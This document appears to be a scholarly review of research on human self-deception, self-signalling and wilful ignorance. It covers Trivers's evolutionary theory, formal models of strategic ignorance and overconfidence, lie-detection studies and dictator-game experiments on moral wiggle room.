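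In a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat as the standard case of self-signalling, subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold and that the direction of the change reveals whether they have a healthy heart. They told some subjects that greater tolerance was the good sign and others the reverse. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the subjects repeated the test, and most of them changed in the direction that meant good news, although how long they held out could not affect the health of their hearts. A significant minority later admitted that they had tried to influence the result, and they were pessimistic about their hearts.

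### Statements that convince nobody

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extended the model from characteristics to beliefs. They begin with an incident one of them witnessed at a gathering of doctoral students. A student with little to show for about six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said she would never finish it, she threw a glass of sherry over him.

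They distinguish her deep belief, which guides what she does and is largely hidden from her, from what she says (her stated belief) and what she feels to be true after hearing herself say it (her experienced belief). If she takes her own words at face value, she feels confident. If she discounts them, she feels little better but still has a reason to say them. She would entirely believe "I won't finish" and could not bear to say it, so she says "I will finish", even though it may reassure her very little. On this reading, she threw the sherry because her friend had said aloud what she was avoiding saying herself.

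To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec recruited 85 Princeton students unfamiliar with Korean writing. Each student saw 100 Korean characters and judged whether each looked more male or more female. An answer earned two cents if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group, but the students got no feedback. They then saw the same characters in a different order. This time they had to guess whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classify it once they saw it. A correct guess and a correct classification each earned two cents.

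A student who has guessed "male" may then see a character that she called female the first time. She can admit that she guessed wrong, or she can decide that it looks male after all. Changing her mind will probably lose her the payment for classifying, and it cannot make her guess correct, because the earlier group's opinion determines the right answer. But it lets her feel that she is guessing well. To vary the temptation to change her mind, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offered a $40 bonus to the three best guessers in one group and to the three best classifiers in the other. The table gives the percentage of trials that followed each pattern.

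| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Matches both the guess and the first classification | 42.2 | 43.8 |
| Changes to match the guess | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Changes although the guess matched the first classification | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Stays the same, so the student admits a wrong guess | 27.8 | 24.3 |

Carelessness should have produced changes towards the guess and away from it equally often. Changes towards it were more common in both groups, by 6.6 percentage points with the bonus for classifying and by 14.8 with the bonus for guessing. The two groups changed their minds at similar rates, in 30 and 32 per cent of trials, so the bonus mainly affected the direction of the changes. This is good evidence that the wish for good news biased the students' answers.

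The evidence about awareness is weaker. The twenty students who showed a moderate bias confirmed their guesses 63 per cent of the time and became more confident after doing so. The thirty who showed a strong bias confirmed 76 per cent of their guesses, far more than blind guessing would produce, and did so quickly and without becoming more confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec conclude that the moderately biased group believed their own answers and that the strongly biased group discounted them. The researchers did not measure awareness, but inferred it from how often people confirmed. A student who misunderstood the rules and thought that her own classification decided whether her guess was right would also have confirmed quickly without feeling more confident.

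Other research suggests that people correct too little for their own bias. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) studied people who cheated on a test and took their inflated scores as a sign of ability. The participants gave up this belief only after repeated evidence of their true ability, and the experience did not make them less likely to deceive themselves again.

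The Princeton students misjudged how well they were guessing, but that does not show they were ignorant of a motive. To show that, researchers would have to ask them whether the bonus had influenced how they saw the characters, and find that those it had influenced sincerely denied it.

### Why choosing ignorance does not give a person away

If people judge themselves by their acts, declining to look is also an act, and it seems an incriminating one. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, examine why it might still protect a person's self-image. In their model, she decides whether to make a sacrifice that costs her c. It brings others a benefit w with probability p, and otherwise nothing. She can first find out which is the case. Her utility is

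a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ].

Here a is 1 if she makes the sacrifice and 0 if she doesn't, W is the actual benefit to others, and θ is how much she cares about it. I is 1 if she looks and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the utility she loses by looking. E[θ] is an observer's estimate of her altruism, based on what she did and what she knew, and μ is how much she cares about that estimate. The observer may be another person, but Grossman and van der Weele are mainly interested in an observer within her own mind. Some people in the model care about neither others nor their image.

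If the sacrifice is likely enough to help and looking costs little or nothing, the model has an equilibrium with a threshold level of altruism. People above the threshold look, and make the sacrifice if it will help. People below it who still care about their image stay ignorant and keep their money. Completely selfish people also keep their money, and at least some of them look if looking is free, since they have no image to protect.

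Suppose that looking is free and that 20 per cent of people are completely selfish, with a θ of 0. Another 40 per cent are mildly altruistic, with a θ of 0.2, and the remaining 40 per cent are strongly altruistic, with a θ of 0.8. The sacrifice costs 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of giving others 20. People who care about their image value it at 9 times their estimated altruism. If everyone looks except the mildly altruistic, a mildly altruistic person has these possibilities.

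| What happens | Outcome | Image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't look and keeps her money | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| She looks, it would help, and she makes the sacrifice | −6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| She looks, it would help, and she keeps her money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She looks, it would not help, and she keeps her money | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If she looks and finds that the sacrifice would help, she will make it, because 1.2 is better than nothing. Looking is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8, or 1.56 on average. Staying ignorant is worth 1.8, so she would give up as much as 0.24 to avoid looking.

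Staying ignorant lowers the estimate of her altruism from 0.4, the population average, to 0.2. A knowing refusal would lower it to 0, because only completely selfish people look, see that they could help and refuse. She can also truthfully say that she would have helped if she had known. In the full model, only people just below the dividing line can say this. Those who care still less would have refused, and they benefit because they can't be told apart from those who would have helped.

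A person is more inclined to stay ignorant when she has more reason to think others need her help. If the sacrifice had a 50 per cent chance of helping, looking would be worth 3, so she would look. At 90 per cent, she can be fairly sure that looking would oblige her to make the sacrifice.

The model can also explain why some people avoid the facts when they can, even though they would behave well if they had to know them. When everyone knows that the sacrifice would help, keeping the money makes a person look completely selfish, so she gives it up to avoid that impression. When learning the facts is optional, some selfish people learn them out of curiosity, so learning them is a weaker sign of virtue and declining to learn them does less damage to a person's image.

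Grossman and van der Weele acknowledge that their model has another equilibrium, in which ignorance is the most shameful choice. In that equilibrium, nobody who cares about self-image stays ignorant as long as the information costs little. The theory therefore allows strategic ignorance without predicting it, and they treat which equilibrium occurs as an empirical question. In their own experiments, some people paid to stay ignorant.

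The model explains why a person may choose not to learn whether her sacrifice would help. But Grossman and van der Weele, like Bodner and Prelec, assume that she doesn't know how much she cares about others. If she could learn θ by introspection, her opinion of herself would be the same whatever she did, and she would have nothing to gain by avoiding the facts. Self-signalling thus shows how people may behave if they don't know their own motives, but not why they don't know them.

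### Whether part of the mind must know the motive

Someone who deceives another person knows the truth and hides it. If self-deception works the same way, some part of the mind must know the motive to hide it from the rest. The psychologists Gur and Sackeim accepted this in 1979 and defined a self-deceived person as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of one of them and has a motive for staying unaware. The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that most self-deception does not require contradictory beliefs, and that a wish can bias how people treat evidence without any part of them intending it.

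The two models of successive selves avoid the problem. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, nobody ever has the missing fact. In Bénabou and Tirole's, the student knows about her failure at one time and has forgotten it at another, so she need not hold both beliefs at once.

Self-signalling requires more, because the motive influences the person's choice while the person remains ignorant of it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe an actor, which chooses, and an interpreter, which sees the choice and grades the motive behind it. The actor wants a better grade than it deserves. The mathematics requires only that the motive influence the choice, not that the actor know what the motive is. The woman who gives to the beggar can be ungenerous without having any belief about her generosity, just as Chrysippus' dog acts on a belief without knowing that it has one.

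Her choice must also respond to how it will make her feel about herself, but that response could come from habit. If she has felt good after giving and bad after refusing, she may come to give without any part of her working out what giving would prove about her. Similarly, people in the envelope game can learn not to look by imitating others, without ever understanding why not looking benefits them.

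Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think Quattrone and Tversky's results imply that whatever changed the subjects' tolerance of cold must have registered both their natural tolerance and the altered one. This seems unnecessary, because a wish for good news could make the pain easier or harder to bear without any comparison between the two levels.

A stroke patient whom Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied in 1994 provides better evidence that a person can register something and deny it. The stroke damaged the right half of his brain, and he seemed unaware of things on his left. When asked whether a display contained a target, he was slow to say no if there was none, as one would expect of someone who had to search the whole display. If there was a target on the left, he said no much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on the right, so he had evidently noticed it. His case shows that such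 a division is possible, but not that ordinary people hide their motives in this way, because he had a brain injury and was denying an object in front of him.

### Why anyone should care about self-image

These models depend on people wanting to think well of themselves, which Grossman and van der Weele assume. An evolutionary explanation has to account for this desire, because natural selection acts on what animals do regardless of how they feel, as Trimmer and colleagues point out. If two people behave identically, the one who is happier with herself has no evolutionary advantage. If she makes sacrifices only to preserve her good opinion of herself, she seems to be at a disadvantage.

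Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that the taste helps people to persist. One good day's work on a dissertation hardly changes the chance of finishing it, and any outside reward is years away, so a person needs to reward herself in the meantime. If her feelings and intentions could earn the reward, she could get it just by intending to work. The part of the mind that gives the reward therefore works better if it judges only by her acts, as an outsider would, and has no access to her motives. On this view, ignorance of one's own motives keeps the reward tied to actual work, and self-deception is a side effect.

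They contrast their theory, in which people are unsure what they are like and worry about it, with Trivers's, in which people are untroubled by motives they know nothing about. This worry could explain why people like the doctoral student who threw her drink become angry when someone questions a flattering belief. Someone who was simply mistaken would have less reason to be angry.

Under this proposal, a system that judges by acts can still reward the wrong ones. For example, it could reward a person for announcing that she will finish a chapter, which is much easier than writing it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec do not estimate whether the gain in persistence outweighs the losses from such misplaced rewards. The proposal also fits achievement better than morality. It explains why a person might reward herself for progress towards her own goals, but not why she would make sacrifices to see herself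 as kind, as Grossman and van der Weele's model requires.

For kindness, the more likely benefit is social. Grossman and van der Weele note that the taste for a good image could represent the material advantages of being well thought of by others, and von Hippel and Trivers propose that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that this proposal overlooks the moral discomfort of deceiving and the question of whether people believe what they tell themselves. They suggest that people deceive themselves because they want to see themselves as moral. *Protesting too much* allows that people who succeed may, as a side benefit, deceive others without guilt if those others value the same trait. This account starts from the wish to be moral, so it does not explain why selection would have produced that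 wish.

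## The evolutionary theory that motives are hidden from oneself to hide them from others

Trivers bases his theory on how others react when they suspect a hidden aim. He argues that a person who doesn't know her own motive is less likely to reveal it, so natural selection may have favoured minds that keep some motives out of awareness. The theory does not assume that people want to think well of themselves.

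### The argument step by step

A manager might recommend closing a department because its head is her main rival for promotion, and without him she would probably get the post. She would tell the directors that the closure would save money. She may know her motive and lie about it, or she may sincerely believe that she cares only about the savings.

Trivers's argument starts from the contest among animals between deceit and its detection. Its distinctive claim is that awareness of deceiving can give the deceiver away. His 1976 foreword makes this point in a sentence about deceivers betraying themselves by "the subtle signs of self-knowledge", which Pinker (2011) greatly admires in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*.

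Von Hippel and Trivers develop this idea into three advantages of self-deception over lying. The best known is that self-deceivers show fewer signs of deception. A liar may be nervous about being caught, and if she tries to control her nerves, she may look stiff or speak at a higher pitch. She may also hesitate, because making up a story and keeping it consistent takes attention. Someone who believes what she is saying doesn't have to control such nerves or make up a story.

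Self-deception also saves mental effort, which would be useful even if nobody were looking for signs of lying. A manager who is lying has to remember her real reason to avoid mentioning it, which leaves her less attention for the directors' questions.

The remaining advantage of self-deception is a lighter punishment if the motive is discovered, because people usually punish deliberate deceit more severely than an honest mistake. If the directors work out what the manager was after, they may dismiss her if they think she lied, but may only stop asking for her advice if they think she had fooled herself too.

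Von Hippel and Trivers also apply the theory to people who are not telling a particular lie. People who overrate themselves can appear more confident than they have reason to be, and others may reward them with trust, status or cooperation.

### An illustrative inequality

A simple inequality, which is an illustration and does not come from von Hippel and Trivers, shows how these advantages combine. Let G be what the manager gains if the directors believe her. They detect her real motive with probability p if she lies and q if she deceives herself. Her punishment is then F for lying or f for self-deception. Lying costs her L in mental effort, and self-deception costs her E, the harm she does herself by acting on a false belief. Her average payoffs are

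lying: (1 − p)G − pF − L

self-deception: (1 − q)G − qf − E.

Subtracting one from the other shows that self-deception is better when

(p − q)G + pF − qf + L > E.

Suppose that G is 10, F is 20, f is 10, L is 1 and E is 3. If the directors detect 30 per cent of liars and 20 per cent of self-deceivers, the left side is 1 + 6 − 2 + 1 = 6. This is 3 more than E, so self-deception is better by 3. The table compares this case with three others.

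| Assumptions | Lying | Self-deception |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, q = 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| p = q = 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| p = q = 0.3, and both receive the heavier punishment | 0 | −2 |
| p = q = 0.05 | 7.5 | 6 |

When p equals q, the inequality reduces to p(F − f) + L > E. Self-deception then conceals no better than lying does, but it can still be the better strategy because it saves effort and reduces the punishment. The lighter punishment matters little when detection is rare, which is why lying is better in the last row.

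The difference between F and f is hard to maintain, because a liar can also claim to have fooled herself. If the directors can't tell whether her claim is true, they have no basis for treating her differently from a manager who did fool herself. The lighter punishment therefore depends on some evidence of sincerity, such as a private diary in which the manager wrote only about costs.

The inequality also omits the option of being honest. If admitting her interest in the outcome gave the manager a payoff of 2, self-deception would still be her best option in the first case, but honesty would be better in the second.

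E may include harm unrelated to the original deception. Humphrey (2011) objects in *It takes a thief to catch a thief* that people who are blind to their own deceit are likely to lose insight into other people's. A manager who can't see the ambition behind her own talk of savings may not recognise it in a colleague. This harm is especially relevant to motives, since people often work out why others act by asking why they would do the same thing themselves.

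### Why motives may be easier to hide than facts

The directors can check the manager's figures, and an accountant may find an error in them however sincerely she believes them. But nobody can directly check her motive for the proposal. The directors can judge it only from her manner and conduct, so sincerity may reduce the risk of detection more when she misstates her motive than when she misstates a fact. Her conduct can still reveal her motive. If every department she has recommended closing belonged to a rival, the directors can draw the same kind of conclusion that Trivers drew from his trips.

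How people judge an act also depends heavily on its motive. The directors might accept a proposal from someone they thought impartial but reject the same proposal from someone who stood to gain from it. The manager can therefore benefit from hiding her motive even if everything she says about the department is true.

A false belief about her own motive may also do her less harm than other false beliefs would. If she wrongly believed that an efficient department was wasteful, she would make bad decisions about it, but if she is wrong only about her motive, she can still act on her ambition. She will notice vacancies and make friends with influential directors without ever having to say what she wants. She will go wrong mainly when a decision depends on knowing her motive, for example if she turns down a better job elsewhere because she thinks promotion doesn't interest her.

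Some features of motives make self-deception less useful for hiding them. Lying about a motive usually takes little effort, because the liar can leave out one reason and repeat another that may be partly true, whereas an invented alibi has many more details to keep consistent. Self-deception also removes only the signs that a person knows her motive. The manager may still brighten whenever someone mentions the vacant post, and an observant director could infer what she wants even if she doesn't know it herself.

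### The press secretary

In his book, Kurzban uses a government press secretary to illustrate how this ignorance might work. A press secretary who has never heard of a scandal can sincerely deny it, so the rest of the administration has good reason not to tell him. Kurzban argues that the mind consists of many specialised systems, or modules, and that one of them explains our conduct to others. It does this better without damaging information that other modules hold.

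Visual illusions show that some mental systems do not share all their information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outward on one line and inward on the other. The line with inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both, because the system that judges length does not use what the person knows.

If the whole mind is like this, it is no longer puzzling how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with “self-deception”*, agrees with von Hippel and Trivers that being wrong can be socially advantageous, but doubts that there is a "self" to deceive. One module has accurate information about the manager's ambition, and the module that controls what the manager tells the directors does not, so neither module holds contradictory beliefs or has lied to itself.

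The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this picture in a 2011 review of Kurzban's book in the London Review of Books. Fodor accepts that many perceptual systems are modules but denies that the rest of the mind is made of them. He points out that someone who believes two things will usually believe both together. For example, a person who knows that her train leaves at ten and that it is now half past nine can tell that she has half an hour. If those beliefs were in separate modules and nothing combined them, it would be hard to explain how she reached that conclusion.

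Kurzban also argues that modules explain why preferences depend on circumstances, as when someone likes wine but not at breakfast. Fodor replies that this explanation is no simpler than an ordinary theory, because Kurzban needs a separate module for every combination of drink and occasion that the ordinary theory would list. Fodor thinks people often act successfully when much is at stake because some central system draws inferences from everything they believe.

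A defender of the press secretary model can concede much of this. The model requires only one barrier, between the systems that guide conduct and the system that explains it, and the rest of the mind could be as unified as Fodor claims. But his objection is harder to avoid for motives. To get her rival's department closed, the manager has to combine her ambition with what she knows about the budget, the directors and the rival himself. The illusion of length doesn't depend on such a wide range of knowledge. A motive so widely available to her planning ought to be available to speech as well, unless something specific prevents it.

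It is also unclear how the barrier could keep out the right information. A real administration has staff who can judge what would embarrass it. The mind might not need to make that judgment if natural selection never built a connection between motives and speech. But such a fixed barrier would hide ambition in a job interview, where it is welcome, as well as in a proposal to close a rival's department, where it is embarrassing. If people hide their ambition only when it would embarrass them, something in the mind must respond both to the motive and to how others would take it.

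### Whether the mind has to store the truth

Pinker reserves the word "self-deception" for minds with two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one distorted, in which the part with the accurate one controls what information reaches the other. The distorted representation serves to impress other people, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. Pinker considers a distorted representation without this arrangement to be only an error. For example, a thermostat that reads too high is not deceiving itself, even if its owner sets it higher to compensate.

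He applies this test to an experiment by Epley and Whitchurch (2008), who altered photographs of participants' faces to make them more or less attractive. The participants tended to pick a more attractive version as their own face. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that the brain also holds a more accurate picture, or that anything is suppressing it. If not, he thinks a simple bias explains the result.

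Von Hippel and Trivers use the term more broadly. They argue that people can mislead themselves by not looking for facts they would dislike, much as they can mislead others by withholding facts. Someone who stops reading reviews of her work after the first good one may end up with too high an opinion of it, even though she has no accurate opinion of it, conscious or unconscious.

The drawbacks of self-ignorance depend on which of these accounts is right. An accurate record could correct the person's behaviour, which would lower E, but it could also leak. Without such a record, neither can happen. Motives may escape this trade-off, because the manager's ambition can guide her behaviour without any part of her mind containing the thought that she is ambitious. By Pinker's test, she would then not be deceiving herself, even if her ignorance had evolved because it helped people to mislead others.

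The accounts also lead researchers to look for different evidence. If the mind stores the truth about a motive, a large enough reward for accuracy or an indirect test might reveal it. If the mind doesn't store it, no reward will help, and people will have to infer the motive from their behaviour, as an observer would.

### Whether people can detect lies

The main objection to Trivers's theory is that ordinary lies seem to succeed well enough. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether others were lying. These people were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies but mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies.

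When judgments are this poor and one statement in ten is a lie, a listener who thinks he has heard a lie should raise his estimate that it is one only from 10 to about 12 per cent. In an earlier review, DePaulo and colleagues (2003) found that most of the behaviour they examined had little or no connection with lying, which helps to explain why the judgments are so poor. If liars' behaviour hardly reveals their lies, people have little to gain by believing their own lies.

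Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these studies make lies unusually hard to detect. The liars are mostly strangers to their judges and have little to lose, and the judges usually can't question them. Outside the laboratory, people often lie to friends and colleagues who know how they normally behave, and getting caught can have serious consequences. They cite research by Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) on how well friends detect each other's lies as they get to know each other.

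The reply is reasonable, particularly because human ancestors lived among people they knew well. But it shows only that the studies may underestimate how well people detect deception, not that people detect it well. Questioning may also help less than one would expect. Levine and McCornack (2001) discuss a well-known finding that people tend to seem more honest when questioned, whether or not they are lying.

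Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue instead that people register lies without being aware of it. They cite reactions in the brain and body, and indirect judgments of the speaker, as signs of this. An accusation can damage a relationship, so in their account people become aware of a lie only when missing it would be worse than showing distrust. If they are right, a listener who says he believes the manager may still react to her lie, perhaps by feeling less warmly towards her.

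Franz and von Luxburg (2015), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, disputed one of the experiments behind this idea after reanalysing its data and finding that the indirect reactions hardly distinguished liars from truth-tellers. Average reactions to the two groups can differ even when the reactions to any one person reveal almost nothing about whether that person is lying. Such a small difference could still affect evolution if it influenced many encounters, but it would not justify much confidence in a listener's hunches.

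People often discover lies through something other than the liar's manner. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Self-deception offers little protection against such discoveries. If the manager sent an email asking about her rival's post, the directors are as likely to see it whether she has deceived herself or lied. In this case p equals q, so any advantage of self-deception must come from saving effort or from a lighter punishment.

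### Whether leaked signs make ignorance observable

Leaked signs could satisfy the observability condition only if they separated people who know something from people who don't, and laboratory studies suggest they do this badly. In the envelope game with the payoffs used earlier, a helper whose partner stays earns 2 if she keeps the envelope closed and 3 if she looks in secret. Suppose her partner leaves whenever he suspects she has looked, and detects secret looks no better than people detect lies. He will then stay with 53 per cent of helpers who looked and 61 per cent of those who did not. Looking in secret earns 1.59 on average and not looking earns 1.22, so she will look.

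Trivers's theory can work with weaker signs, because listeners need only be slightly more suspicious of people who know they are deceiving, without having to recognise that someone is ignorant. The manager's case shows how large the benefit might be. Let p be 0.47 and q 0.39, and let the directors punish both equally, at 20. The lower risk of detection then adds 0.8 in expected gains and 1.6 in avoided punishment. The effort she saves brings the advantage of self-deception to 3.4, barely more than the 3 she loses by it. However, at such high rates of suspicion, she loses on average whether she lies or deceives herself, and would do better to make no proposal.

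Close acquaintances can do better than someone making a single judgment in a laboratory, because they see the same person many times. If each occasion provides a little independent evidence, the evidence adds up. But they also see what the person does, which may expose a motive he does not know he has. The aunt in the earlier example might never detect guilt in her nephew's voice but still notice that he visits whenever she has seen her solicitor.

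Listeners may also adapt to self-deception. If many people sincerely misstate their motives, sincerity becomes weaker evidence of good motives, and the directors should discount a proposal from anyone who stands to gain by it. Self-deception would still protect the manager from a charge of lying, but it would win her less trust.

Trivers's theory has a further difficulty if self-deceivers don't quite believe what they say. *Protesting too much* points out that self-deceptive statements can have a ritual quality and often don't match what the speaker thinks. A man who keeps insisting that he isn't jealous tends to make his friends more suspicious. For the theory to work, people have to believe the false account well enough to sound as if they have no reason to insist on it.

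### Self-deception as a by-product

Self-deception may have evolved as a side effect of other features of the human mind, with no purpose of its own. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues for this view in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007). A spandrel is the roughly triangular space that results whenever builders put arches side by side. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for traits that arise as side effects of others.

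Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception*, names three possible sources of the biases that von Hippel and Trivers describe: a natural tendency to self-enhancement, a tendency to use reasoning to find support for what one already thinks, and a lack of access to unconscious processes. He also doubts that self-deception helps people communicate. Biased beliefs can make it harder to convince others, and a lie that the speaker comes to believe can damage a relationship more than one she knows is false, because she may not see what she has to put right and may keep defending her story after her friends have stopped believing it.

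Huang and Bargh (2011) suggest that goals guided behaviour before any central self evolved. Such goals can still operate independently of the self, and may produce results that look like self-deception. On this account, the manager's ambition directs her behaviour without her knowing because it belongs to an older system than the one she uses to give reasons. This would explain her ignorance without assuming that she benefits from fooling the directors.

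These by-product accounts explain ignorance of motives more easily than they explain flattering mistakes about them. The manager has no access to her motive, so she has to guess it. Mercier can explain why she guesses that she cares about savings by appealing to self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself favorably. But that tendency also needs an explanation, and if it evolved because a flattering self-image impresses other people, Mercier's account relies on part of Trivers's theory.

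Researchers could test the two views by varying who is listening. If self-deception evolved to mislead others, people should misstate their motives more when an audience might disapprove, and most of all when the audience is hard to fool. If it is a by-product, people should make similar mistakes in private and about motives that nobody minds. Either result would leave some doubt, because a habit that evolved to mislead others might persist in private, and people might learn to use a by-product where it helps them.

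### Models of deception and overconfidence

Verbal arguments can't settle whether the advantages of self-deception outweigh its disadvantages, but formal models at least make explicit the conditions under which they would. Heller and Mohlin, in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), model when it pays to deceive others about one's motives. Each individual in the model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Sophistication carries a fitness penalty, but it lets an individual deceive less sophisticated opponents about her preferences and intentions in some encounters. In the remaining encounters, the players can see each other's preferences.

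Their main result is that, broadly, only efficient outcomes, in which the population does as well as the game allows, can be stable. Under some further assumptions, such an outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Suppose everyone cooperates, and a newcomer can gain 5 by cheating an opponent she has deceived. If she manages this in one encounter out of five, her average gain is 1. Cooperation will survive if the sophistication she needs lowers her payoff by more than 1, but if it lowers it by less, deceivers can invade.

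The preferences in this model correspond to motives, but the deceivers have no reason to be ignorant of them. The model therefore identifies conditions for deception but does not include self-deception. If self-deception reduced the disadvantages of lying, as von Hippel and Trivers believe, cooperation would be stable in fewer cases.

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models a false belief about oneself. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost, and the stronger one wins. They see each other's strength imperfectly, and some overestimate or underestimate their own. Each claims the resource if she believes she is stronger. In this model, overconfidence evolves when the resource is valuable enough compared with the cost of fighting.

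An invented example shows why. Suppose the resource is worth 10, a fight costs 2, and an individual has a 40 per cent chance of winning if her rival also claims the resource. By claiming it, she gains 4 − 2, or 2, on average if her rival also makes a claim, and the full 10 if her rival backs down, so she should claim it even though she is probably weaker. Under the model's rule, she doesn't claim it if she judges her strength accurately. If she is overconfident enough to think herself stronger, she claims it and does better. If a fight cost 6, she would lose 2 on average whenever her rival fought, so overconfidence would help only if rivals often backed down.

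In this model, the individual benefits from her error only because it changes what she does. Nobody's confidence affects anyone else's beliefs, so this is not a model of Trivers's theory. It is also about strength, which a fight can reveal, rather than motives.

### Biased action without biased belief

The overconfident individual could do just as well if she recognised that her chance of winning was 40 per cent and made a claim whenever the expected payoff was positive. McKay and Efferson (2010) emphasise this difference between biased behaviour and biased belief in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. When mistakes in one direction are more harmful than mistakes in the other, selection should favour behaviour that avoids the more harmful ones, but people need not hold false beliefs to behave this way. For example, people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds even if they think it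 is probably a drill.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) apply similar reasoning to overconfidence and self-deception in *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases*. They argue that explanations based on winning conflicts or deceiving others were still incomplete, partly because researchers had not distinguished biases in thinking from biases in outcomes. Selection acts on outcomes, and different combinations of beliefs and decision rules can produce the same outcome.

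Pinker goes further and argues that selection should normally change the rule. He imagines someone who looks at a thermometer every morning and then dresses too warmly. She could fix this by adjusting the thermometer to read five degrees too high or by putting on her sweater at a lower temperature. But she also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring her potted plants indoors, and if it reads 35°F when the temperature is 30°F, she will leave them out to freeze. Changing her rule for wearing the sweater would correct that decision without distorting every other decision that depends on the thermometer.

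Pinker's argument counts against the idea that false confidence evolved to help people motivate themselves. If people take too few worthwhile risks, selection could make them more willing to accept a 35 per cent chance of success, without persuading them that the chance is 70 per cent. Similarly, Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain how confidence helps people like their student compensate for a present bias they already have, but not why selection did not reduce that bias instead.

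Pinker makes an exception for beliefs that affect an audience. The directors respond to how sincere the manager seems as well as to what she proposes, so changing her rule for making proposals would not have the same effect. His objection is also weaker for motives than for temperatures, because fewer decisions depend on being right about why one acted.

*Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs* (Ramírez and Marshall, 2015) answers part of the objection to Johnson and Fowler. In its model, individuals compare the costs and benefits of each action and choose the one they estimate to be best. Self-deceivers can still be the most successful in some circumstances, even when nobody deceives anyone else. Ramírez and Marshall then let individuals deceive each other and assume, as Trivers does, that self-deception lowers the cost of deceiving others effectively. Selection then favours individuals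 who deceive themselves as they deceive others.

The result shows that Trivers's theory is coherent, but the model assumes that self-deception makes it easier to deceive others. Selection might instead have made deception easier by producing liars who stay calm. A manager who knew her motive and showed no sign of it would be as convincing as a self-deceiver and would avoid the harm of a false belief. Trivers's theory therefore requires that awareness of the truth be hard to hide. This is plausible for a complicated alibi, since inventing one takes up the liar's attention. It is less plausible for a motive, which a person can often hide by giving one respectable reason and saying no more.

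## Experiments in which people choose not to know

The models in the preceding sections predict that people will sometimes refuse free information. Experimenters can test this by offering people such information, usually about how a choice will affect someone else.

### The moral wiggle room game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether generosity in laboratory games really shows concern for how others fare. They used a dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides what both they and the other player (the recipient) get. In the baseline condition, the dictator chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Choosing B therefore cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more.

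In the hidden-information condition, dictators still saw that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but they did not see the recipient's payments. They knew only that the game had two equally likely versions.

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

A dictator could click a button to find out which version she was playing, at no charge, or she could choose without clicking.

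In the baseline, 74 per cent of dictators chose the even split. In the hidden-information condition, 44 per cent never clicked. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that only 37 per cent of the dictators in this condition whose interests conflicted with the recipient's chose the even split. Among those who had clicked, 75 per cent chose it, much as in the baseline, while all those who had not clicked took the $6. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

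Larson and Capra saw other possible reasons for not clicking. A click takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to think causing harm by doing nothing is less wrong than causing it by acting. They therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payments and one that did not, and every dictator had to open one. Dictators also took their own cash from envelopes, so the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

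Even so, 53 per cent opened the uninformative folder, and all of them took the $6. When interests conflicted, 22 per cent of choices were generous, compared with 78 per cent in the baseline. Unlike in the original experiment, most dictators who looked and found a conflict also kept the extra dollar. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient could not be sure they had known. But only half of the 54 students were dictators, so each percentage is based on only a few people.

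### How common avoidance is

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this game. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

The rate of ignorance varies widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 of the published articles behind the meta-analysis and found rates from 16 to 73 per cent. In 11 of the 14, more than a third of participants stayed ignorant. The median rate was 44 per cent, the same as the rate in the original experiment.

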